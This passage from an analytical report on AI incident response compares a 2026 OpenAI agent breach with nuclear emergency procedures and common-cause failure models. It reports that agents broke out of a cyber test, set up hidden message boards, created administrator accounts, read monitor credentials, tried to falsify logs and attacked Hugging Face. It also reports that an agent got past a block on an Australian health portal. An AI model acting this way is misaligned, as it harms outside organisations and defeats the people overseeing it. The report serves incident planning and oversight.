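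The response on 5 July was quick and competent for a single broken service. Staff took the service offline the same day and told its developer about the flaw the next day. But the people in charge either did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, although the responders of 27 June had found one. So they repaired the service and did not address the agents' behaviour. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were on the internet again, and later on 8 July they started a new message board. At Fukushima, too, staff had information about Unit 1 that did not reach the people directing the response.

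Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' criticism seems fair for 27 June, when stopping one test would have caused little disruption. It is less fair for 5 July, when staff did act, but on too narrow a view of the problem.

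OpenAI and Hugging Face then investigated the same incident separately for several days. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI knew that its agents had been misbehaving, but not that they had attacked another company. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two investigations were connected when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found an internet address belonging to OpenAI during its investigation. OpenAI made its part in the attack public the next day, 21 July.

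### How long it took to stop

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. During the delay, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents tampered with the tool, but responders could no longer assume it would show them everything.

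On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards, and blocked the test from running. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the family, little used but still running, and shut it down. The shutdown took ten days, partly because OpenAI did not know everywhere its models were running. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

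The agents on 19 July, some of which ran on a different experimental model, regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the runs of 11 to 13 July had not ended the danger, because later agents could continue the earlier work.

METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about how far the records can be trusted. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read the logs of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small false passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two claims may concern different records. If METR is right, a log could show a command that an agent never actually ran, and mislead responders as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

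METR's evidence has limits. Its researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to the conclusions. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the account of missed warnings is OpenAI's own. That account is mostly believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI also argues that its present system, which uses AI to monitor models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves more caution because it favors OpenAI and METR did not check it. An alert alone would not have been enough anyway, since the responders received one two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

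### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI found an earlier incident while reviewing its models' behaviour after July. On 18 June, an agent in another internal test was looking up public spending on medicines in Australia. A statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information, but the agent still got into non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

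The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared normal.

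The delays were much more serious. The dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* show that nobody noticed the access for 54 days, until OpenAI came across it on 11 August. The company took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and did so on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox that outside researchers normally use to report security flaws. The agency took five more days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, which helps the government deal with cyberattacks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the following week.

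OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false report would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it suspected a connection, and it could have sent Australia a provisional warning too. On 26 August, halfway through that month, OpenAI had published a plan, still in development, to settle who decides on notifying affected parties. The episode suggests why the plan was needed.

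Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but Australia depended on the developer to notice the problem, recognise what it had found and tell someone who would act on it. A playbook that begins when an organisation detects a problem would not have helped Services Australia before 10 September.

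There have been more incidents than these two. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

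### Deciding when to respond

Most AI playbooks concern loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but they disagree on how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warned that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It advises developers to write well-defined escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It asks governments to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, consider compulsory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns.

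The alert of 27 June supports Somani and colleagues' point about thresholds. They also expected ordinary cybersecurity tools to be necessary but perhaps insufficient. That was a fair prediction, because an ordinary tool raised the alerts of both 27 June and 19 July but could not assess how important the alerts were.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, rank incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The mildest kind, "deviation", causes some harm but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Both of the 2026 incidents would presumably count as deviations.

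China has a more administrative system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines for generative AI that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Responders follow the four phases that Chinese law sets out for any emergency, from floods to epidemics: prevention, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly once they find a problem, and assess their own performance afterwards.

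One advantage of using a general emergency system for AI incidents is that officials who have handled earthquakes already know who is in charge and how to mobilise resources, so they don't have to settle either question when an incident begins. It is less clear that a list of ten categories would help staff on the first evening. In July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage, took over accounts, stole data and attacked another company, and for weeks the staff saw only one or two of these problems at a time.

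### Limiting and stopping the damage

Stix and colleagues' playbook deals mainly with the time before an incident. Planners using it establish where people will use an AI system, what the system can reach, and what it may do. When assessing where it will be used, they consider whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could cascade into other systems. When assessing what it can reach, they consider every action that a tool makes possible, not just the intended one. Stix and colleagues recommend giving the system only the permissions it needs to do its job.

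These questions fit the July incident well. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, so an internal test would qualify. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for a shared service that they needed for installing software. If a planner had been asked what else the service made possible, they might have noticed that it let supposedly isolated agents see each other's activity. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work on 5 and 6 July. That was sensible but late, and the agents found another way to communicate.

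Zhang and colleagues also favour prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want Chinese developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Such commitments would belong to the first two of China's four phases. They would reduce the number of incidents, but someone would still have to plan the response to those that occur.

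*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest to doing so, but for catastrophes. Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI system needs, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger, and has to happen before anyone relaxes the containment, or the situation returns to what it was. He warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again when the restrictions end.

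Containment measures depend on the kind of incident. If an AI system is deliberately working against responders, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in stages, from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines up to shutting down critical infrastructure. If the cause is accidental, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. He argues that circuit-breakers are politically easy to adopt and that developers could start using them now.

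He also compares circuit-breakers to the emergency shutdown of a reactor. He could have taken the comparison further, because a reactor still needs cooling long after shutdown. Similarly, OpenAI began stopping its test within hours of the July alert but was still finding things to shut down ten days later.

Gruetzemacher's scheme is difficult to use because responders have to know which kind of incident they are facing. The July attack looks accidental by his definition, which includes unplanned coordination between agents. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests that they were trying to take power. Yet they worked around the repairs of 6 July as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap, but staff who treated the attack as an accident might have expected it to end once they had broken the connection between the agents, and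 on 6 July they would have been wrong. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators also had to diagnose a problem before acting on it.

### OpenAI's new rules

The plan OpenAI published after the attack is narrower and more practical than these playbooks. Software that monitors the models' reasoning is supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are called in at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

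Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert is mistaken, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. But staff might still dismiss a similar alert as false if they have an innocent explanation for it. The June responders knew that the activity was real and could explain it by pointing to the test. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that always require escalation should help if it includes agents communicating without permission, which the company's outline gives as an example.

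OpenAI also intends to specify which teams take part in a response and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. It acknowledges that misbehaviour by agents may not fit the usual division between safety and security incidents. In June and July, the people who understood the models and the people who answered the alerts did not get information from each other as early as they needed it.

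### Six questions about long and combined failures

The table sets out some of the advice in these documents on the problems that defeated the nuclear procedures.

| Question | Advice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several systems at once | Look beforehand for failures that could cascade between AI systems and others | Stix and colleagues |
| | Be able to halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test | OpenAI |
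| Longer than a day | Secure food, medicines and backup power so that society can withstand a long shutdown | Gruetzemacher |
| | Plan for recovery and reconstruction as a separate phase | Zhang and colleagues, on China's system |
| Loss of monitoring | Make sure the response works even if detection is poor | Gruetzemacher |
| | Use several independent monitors and test them regularly | OpenAI |
| Relief of staff | Call staff at any hour; the published plan does not mention relief shifts | OpenAI |
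| Outside help | Coordinate with other sectors and countries | Somani and colleagues |
| | Keep a tested AI model on your own machines for investigations | Hugging Face |
| Conditions for restart | Remove the threat before relaxing containment | Gruetzemacher |
| | Name who approves a restart, and review each kind of work separately | OpenAI |

The two most detailed plans address long outages at very different scales. OpenAI's deadlines are in minutes, while Gruetzemacher considers the loss of the power and digital networks on which whole societies depend. He has good reason to care about food and medicine, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. An ordinary company needs a plan between these two scales. The July response took more than a week, and a company that had to withdraw an AI system for that long would need another way to do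 the system's work.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside his framework and wants the response to work well even when detection does not. This advice is right but hard to follow. OpenAI plans a stop that takes effect when nobody answers an alert, which would be a small step towards it. But if the monitoring itself has failed, no alert arrives to start the countdown, so a plan would also need a rule for when the monitoring stops reporting. OpenAI's tests of its monitors could reveal such a failure before an incident, though perhaps not during one.

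The sources give little detail about how staff coped. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend, and the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. This covers the first hour but leaves the same gap that Fukushima's planners left, because it does not provide a second team for the third day, when the people who answered the first alert are tired and know more about the incident than anyone else.

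Outside help was the best part of the July response. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and worked with the developer of the flawed software to repair it. It also gave METR and Redwood unusually wide access. But most of this help came after the attack was over, and much of it went into explaining what had happened. The exchange with Hugging Face on 20 July did the most to clarify the incident, and it happened only because OpenAI had found Hugging Face's credentials. If companies had had a shared channel for comparing unexplained attacks, the two might have made the connection on 16 July, when Hugging Face first described an attacker made up of AI agents.

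Gruetzemacher's condition for restarting applied most clearly in July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July after repairing the damaged service, but the models still tended to look for a way out, and the test still contained the tasks that had prompted them to do so. By his standard, the threat remained and the tests should have stayed off. OpenAI became stricter after 20 July. It kept ExploitGym disabled, did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests, and required a separate decision for each kind of work.

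## Deciding which combined failures to cover

The nuclear industry has two well-developed ways of choosing which combined failures its procedures will cover, but whether either suits AI depends on how closely an AI incident resembles a reactor accident.

### Is a reactor a fair comparison?

AI systems differ from nuclear reactors in one important respect, which is that people can often switch them off. A model does nothing once its servers lose power, whereas a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. For many AI incidents, stopping the system is enough. A shop whose chatbot starts offering discounts that don't exist can take it offline and apologise. Stopping works less well when other people's work depends on the system. If a hospital uses a model to decide which scans its radiologists should read first, stopping the model leaves them with an unsorted queue. Staff also need to know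 where a system is running before they can stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last of one family of experimental models.

People also understand AI failures less well than reactor accidents. Engineers can estimate from basic physics how long a core will last without cooling, and the National Research Council traces some of the earliest estimates to 1975. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a misbehaving agent. AI planners therefore can't use nuclear coping times or failure rates, and they should be suspicious of any exact probability for an AI disaster.

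The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system, unlike a flood, may adapt to the response. OpenAI's agents found another way to communicate after staff removed the first one. Nuclear risk calculations treat most failures as random, which stops making sense if each repair prompts a new failure. Planners wrote the extensive damage mitigation guidelines (EDMG) with attackers in mind, but the guidelines address the damage left after an attack, not attackers who are still active.

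A reactor also stays in one place, and its staff know how many units the site has. But copies of a model may be running in other data centres, or on strangers' computers if the developer has released it for download, so no single company's procedures can cover every copy.

The case for comparing reactors with AI systems is that their failures can follow a similar course. Several reactors or AI systems can fail at once from a shared cause, such as a flooded basement or a faulty software update. Services that depend on them begin to fail soon afterwards. The few people who understand the systems are then needed in several places at once, as they were at Fukushima and at Hugging Face.

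Despite these objections, planners can still list the functions that people cannot do without, assume that several have failed at once, and check whether the remaining staff and equipment could manage. This method should work well for AI outages, where nothing is opposing the responders, and fairly well for accidental misbehaviour. It is weakest against an AI system that works around the response, because a control that works on the first day may not work on the third.

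### Ranking scenarios or assuming the damage

One way to set the scope is to list possible accidents, estimate how likely each is, and plan for those above a threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants new reactors to follow this approach more strictly. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add formal definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, and draft guidance would sort events between the two mainly by how often they are likely to begin. The aim, set by a presidential order of May 2025, is to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

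Ranking directs money to the accidents most likely to happen, but only if the right accident is on the list with roughly the right probability. The NRC acknowledges that designers did not originally have to consider station blackout, and that it added requirements after operating experience revealed the risk. At Fukushima, the list included tsunamis, but only ones less than half as high as the one that hit the plant. The proposed rule would not change how station blackout is treated, but it could let designers drop other events that no regulation specifically covers if they judge them not to be credible.

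The draft guidance would count how often an accident begins, not how often each possible chain of events follows, because counting chains would usually require a full risk assessment. This sensibly saves work, but events that begin equally often can do very different amounts of damage. For example, a burst pipe might disable one pump, while an earthquake might disable every pump on the site.

The alternative is to assume a damage state and ask how staff would cope with it, whatever the cause. After the Fukushima accident, US law began to require this for long power losses. Paragraph (b)(1) of the federal regulation *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (10 CFR 50.155) requires each nuclear plant to plan for losing all AC power and normal access to the ultimate heat sink at the same time. The ultimate heat sink is the river, lake, sea or air that finally takes away the plant's heat. Staff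 would be unable to run their main pumps or remove heat in the usual way.

The plant's strategies must maintain or restore core cooling, containment and spent fuel cooling. Staff must be able to carry them out at every unit on the site at once, whereas the older EDMG guidance assumed one damaged unit. The plan must also provide for help and supplies from off site, either indefinitely or until the site no longer needs the emergency measures.

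Because the cause does not matter, planners can skip much of the argument about probabilities, and staff can use the same portable pumps and generators after a storm, an earthquake or a flood. The procedure also covers accidents that nobody foresaw, provided they disable the same functions.

The rule still depends partly on guesses about causes. Paragraph (b)(1) covers natural events, while paragraph (b)(2) keeps EDMG as a separate requirement for explosions and fires that destroy large areas of a plant. The emergency equipment for natural events needs reasonable protection only against events as severe as those the plant's designers originally assumed. A plant designed for a 6-metre tsunami, as Fukushima Daiichi was, would have to protect its portable pumps only against a 6-metre tsunami. A bigger wave could cause the damage the rule assumes and also wash away the equipment for dealing with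 it.

Planners can also assume too little damage. Paragraph (b)(1) requires them to assume the loss of AC power but does not mention batteries, although Fukushima's Units 1 and 2 lost both. The National Research Council found that neither the regulator's earlier order nor FLEX specifically addressed how to protect batteries. The plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania assumed that they would survive and need only recharging. However, FLEX did ask plants to be able to run one cooling system, read certain instruments and lower the reactor's pressure without battery power.

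For AI, the damage-state method seems the better starting point. Organisations have a reasonable record of how often cloud services fail, which they can use to rank those outages. They have no comparable record for agents that break out of a test, since the first well-documented cases are only months old. But the damage-state method has no natural stopping point, because a planner can always assume that one more thing is missing. Knowing which functions are likely to fail together helps the planner decide where to stop.

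### Estimating the risk to several units

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of combined failures with probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event such as the loss of the grid, trace the sequences of events that could follow depending on which safety systems work, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end badly. A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 to the harm it does to people and property.

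Most assessments cover one reactor and assume that its neighbours are safe. That is a strange assumption for most of the industry. According to IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), a manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, 139 of the world's 191 nuclear power sites have more than one unit. For these sites the IAEA defines three frequencies, each per site per year:

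- Single-unit core damage frequency counts accidents that damage one and only one reactor core.
- Multi-unit core damage frequency counts accidents that damage two or more.
- Site core damage frequency counts accidents that damage at least one, so it is the sum of the single-unit and multi-unit frequencies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried this on a real site with two reactors. Its *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025) estimates that the frequency of accidents that damage both cores is about 10 per cent of the single-unit total. Earthquakes contributed the most.

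Ten per cent is far more than chance would produce. Suppose each reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage in a year. If the two were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be 1 in 100 million. A tenth of the single-unit figure is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher, so nearly all the risk of a double accident would come from things the reactors have in common.

Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, searched the site for those things in three phases. They looked first for events that could strike both reactors, then for resources and equipment that the reactors share or that connect them. In the last phase they looked for identical components, human and organisational links, and ways for an accident to spread from one source of radioactivity to another. This search is probably the most useful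 part of the study to copy, and an AI operator could do a similar one without calculating any probabilities.

The numbers deserve less confidence than the search. Cooper and colleagues used plant information from 2012, so their main results leave out improvements made after Fukushima, which they examine in a separate calculation. They warn that they simplified some technical matters and did not fully address others. The Level 2 and Level 3 calculations were so demanding that the NRC limited them to accidents started by a loss of the grid in bad weather or by a large earthquake. In these cases, the consequences of accidents at both reactors were small compared with the single-unit results.

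Larger sites are even harder to analyse. If each of four reactors could be in any of five operating states, from full power to refuelling, there would be 625 combinations to consider before including any failures. The IAEA reports that analysts have little data on common-cause failures that cross from one unit to another. It also lists as a difficulty radioactive contamination from one unit that stops people working at the next, as happened at Fukushima. The agency tested its method in a case study of a four-unit site, but did not model external floods or high winds.

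Countries have not agreed on safety goals for whole sites either. A working group was still developing a standard for multi-unit assessment in 2026, when the NRC held a conference session titled *Multi-Unit Risk: Are We Ready for This?* If nuclear engineers are unsure after decades of work, AI operators should not expect a trustworthy total for their own combined risks soon.

### A simple model of shared causes

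A much simpler calculation, the beta-factor model, still helps planners decide what to do about backups. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failures matter because they can undo the benefit of redundancy. The model estimates how much of that benefit is lost.

Let *Q* be the probability that a system is out of action when somebody needs it. Let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. The probability splits into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a shared part, β*Q*. Both systems are out of action if each fails independently or if the shared cause strikes, so the probability is approximately:

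((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*

Suppose the hospital has a main model for sorting scans and a second model as its fallback. Each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, so *Q* = 0.01, and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The chance that both are down is (0.009)² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. This is about eleven times as likely as if the failures were independent, when the chance would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements, assuming that the shared cause always takes down every model.

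| Arrangement | Chance that all are down | Expected hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.01 | 88 |
| Two models, fully independent | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Two models, β = 0.1 | 0.00108 | 9.5 |
| Three models, β = 0.1 | 0.00100 | 8.8 |
| Two models, β = 0.05 | 0.00059 | 5.2 |

A third model saves the hospital well under an hour a year, because it doesn't address the shared cause. Halving the shared fraction saves more than four hours. The hospital would therefore do better to move its fallback to a different cloud provider than to buy another model that runs on the same one. These hours are averages, so nine and a half hours a year could mean a few short interruptions each year, or none for five years and then two days without either model.

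These values are invented, and nobody has good ones for AI. The model also leaves out the difficulty of an adapting AI system, which looks for the weak point, because β describes only causes that strike by chance. The model is still useful for correcting the common intuition that two backups are twice as good as one.

### What AI systems share

The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 is the best-known recent example of a large β. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and, in many cases, crash again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that could not start could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

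Less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines crashed, but they were concentrated in large organisations that had all bought the same security software. These organisations often ran it on both their main and backup servers. Few planners would have ranked the scenario "our security software disables every computer" highly. A plan for the damage state "no staff computers work" would have helped, and would also have covered a ransomware attack.

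AI operators face a similar risk, because an operator may use one tool to monitor all its agents. A fault in that tool could leave every agent unmonitored, or stop them all if the operator has set them to halt when monitoring fails.

Cloud services can fail worldwide for much the same reason. On 12 June 2025, Google added a policy to the system that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised. The policy contained blank fields that the software could not handle. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region, so customers who had paid for a backup in another region did not benefit from it. Recovery took longest in one large region, where so many servers restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed.

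The failure also affected people who were not Google customers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, kept part of a storage service on Google's cloud. When that storage failed, Cloudflare's product for logging staff in to their companies' systems and its service for running AI models failed too. On the same day, OpenAI reported trouble with single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services. When logins fail, the models may still be running normally while nobody can get in to use them or, more worryingly, to stop them.

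Cloudflare had a larger failure of its own on 18 November 2025. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that it sends to all its servers to help them recognise automated traffic. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed. For several hours, many people could not reach the websites of ChatGPT or Claude. An office that used one as the fallback for the other could have lost both, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals that train their own models. Someone who reached the models by a different route might still have been able to use them, which is a reason to examine the route as well as the product.

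The models may also share weaknesses. The IAEA advises analysts that common-cause failures between reactors of different types are generally not a concern, but tells them to check, because even units of different ages can contain parts from the same manufacturer. Language models from different companies need a similar check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

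Buying from a different company helped only a little. On the first set, after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

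This complicates using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. The effect was often greater when both models came from the same company. A monitor built on a language model might likewise miss the misbehaviour it is least able to recognise, although marking multiple-choice answers is very different from monitoring agents that attack a network.

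More checks may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all the agreement was error.

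The 60 per cent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail together, so using it as a value for β would be a mistake. The study also predates the current models, which may have even more errors in common if the link with accuracy has held, but that is a guess. The commercial models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs are a practical example of a shared weakness, apparently in their safeguards.

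An operator can find many of these links by listing what the main system and its fallback each need, then looking for anything on both lists. The table does this for the hospital, using roughly the same categories that Cooper and colleagues used for reactors.

| What it needs | Main model | Fallback model | Could one cause stop both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A | Company B | Less likely, but the models may make the same errors |
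| Cloud provider | Provider C | Provider D | Yes, if D relies on C for storage |
| Route to the model | Network company E | Network company E | Yes |
| Staff login | Hospital's single sign-on | Hospital's single sign-on | Yes |
| Monitor | A tool built on A's model | A tool built on A's model | Yes, if A withdraws its model |
| Responders | Two engineers | The same two engineers | Yes, if both are ill or busy |

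The hospital's two models come from different companies and run on different clouds, but there are still five or six ways to lose both. The second row is the easiest to miss, because the hospital has no contract with its supplier's supplier and may have to ask its supplier about it. The hospital cannot remove every link, and some are worth keeping, since a single login is easier to protect than several. It can use the links that remain to decide which losses to plan for together.

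### Damage states for an AI operator

The following list is an inference from these incidents and the nuclear rule, not a published standard. An operator should assume that each state on the list affects the whole organisation at once, as the nuclear rule requires for a site.

- No outside AI model is available, including the fallback. Staff have to do the work by hand or with simpler software.
- Staff cannot log in, or their computers do not work, while the AI systems keep running. Nobody can supervise or stop the systems in the usual way.
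- The monitors have stopped, or staff have reason to distrust the logs, and agents are still at work.
- A model turns out to be unsafe, and the organisation has to withdraw it from every product at the same time. It also loses any monitor or fallback built on the same model.
- An AI system is working around the controls. Staff have to assume the loss of every credential, log and communication channel that it could have reached.

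The nuclear rule combines two losses because either one alone would be much easier to manage. AI operators should also plan for combined losses wherever their map shows a link. The hospital, for example, should plan for losing both models and the staff login together, because a failure at its network company could cause all three losses.

Organisations can still use probability to decide what to prepare for first. Provider outages have happened repeatedly, and a plan for them is fairly cheap, so most organisations should probably begin with the loss of outside models and logins. An organisation that only uses a chatbot to draft letters may not need to go much further. A developer that tests powerful agents should plan for the last state early, even without a good estimate of how often it will occur, because OpenAI's agents had taken control of an internal service days before they attacked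 anyone else.

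## Choosing a procedure when the cause is unknown or instruments fail

During an incident, staff often have to pick a procedure before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Symptom-based procedures let them choose by what they can observe, and work well until the instruments fail.

### Checking functions in a fixed order

By 1985, operators at Farley, a plant in Alabama with two pressurised-water reactors, had two kinds of emergency procedure. One kind helped them identify an accident and recover from it. The other was for combinations of failures that the designers had not planned for, and it did not require a diagnosis. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* is the plant's description of this second kind. Under the system in *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), operators checked six critical safety functions, always in this order:

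1. Subcriticality: the chain reaction has stopped.
2. Core cooling: enough water reaches the fuel to carry its heat away.
3. Heat sink: the steam generators can take that heat from the reactor.
4. Integrity: the reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress from pressure or sudden cooling.
5. Containment: the outer barrier is sound.
6. Inventory: the amount of cooling water is within its normal limits.

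The order follows the barriers between the fuel's radioactivity and the public, starting with the fuel itself. Water inventory comes last because a dangerous shortage would already have shown up under core cooling.

For each function, operators work through a status tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether reactor power is below 5 per cent. Each path ends in a colour. Red means that the function is in jeopardy and operators must act immediately, orange means that they must act promptly, yellow means that they may need to act, and green means that there is no problem. Every ending except green also gives the procedure for restoring the function. Operators deal with all the reds first, in the order the functions are listed, then the oranges, then the yellows. A red for containment therefore comes after a red for core cooling but before an orange for core cooling.

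This decides most priorities before an accident happens. However, the trees rank problems only within a single reactor, so they do not help staff choose between two reactors that are both red.

### A boiling-water reactor loses water

The companies that run boiling-water reactors have an association, the BWR Owners' Group, which writes generic guidelines that each plant adapts. Under the BWR Owners' Group's *Emergency Procedure and Severe Accident Guidelines* (1997), operators start the procedure for controlling the reactor if any one of four things happens:

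- The water level falls below a set point, about 4.5 metres above the fuel in the sample figures.
- The reactor's pressure rises above about 7.2 MPa.
- The pressure in the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor, rises slightly above normal.
- The reactor needs to shut down, but its power is above 3 per cent or operators cannot tell what it is.

The cause makes no difference. Crossing one of these limits does not prove there is an emergency, so operators can start early without having to declare one.

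Operators first shut the reactor down if it has not shut itself down. Then they control water level, pressure and power at the same time, because a change in one can upset the others. The table uses the sample figures to show how they manage the water level when a pipe is leaking and the level is falling.

| Water level | What operators do |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.5 metres above the fuel | Bring it back with the plant's main pumps |
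| Still too low | Keep the fuel covered, adding water from backup sources such as the fire system or another unit |
| Falling below the top of the fuel | Start every available pump, even at the risk of damaging it |
| Approaching 0.8 metres below the top of the fuel | Open the relief valves so that low-pressure pumps can inject water |
| Cannot be brought back above that point | Leave the emergency operating procedures (EOPs) and begin flooding the containment |

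If no pump is running, operators wait to open the relief valves until the water is about 1.1 metres below the top of the fuel, rather than 0.8 metres. They wait because steam from the covered part of the fuel still cools the exposed part for a while, and opening the valves would lose water.

If the control rods have not gone in fully, the operators handling power may have to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. Those handling pressure gradually cool the reactor until its water is below 100 °C. The crew can leave the procedures once they have determined that the emergency is over, but the BWR Owners' Group warns that normal readings alone do not establish this.

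A plant may still have separate procedures for fires, earthquakes or blackouts, provided they do not contradict the general ones, but this is hard to achieve. According to the National Research Council, an advisory committee to the US regulator found that some fire procedures had operators cut power to major electrical equipment in ways that might not fit the EOPs. Crews in real fires had found it difficult to follow both sets of procedures.

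### Deciding when to leave the EOPs

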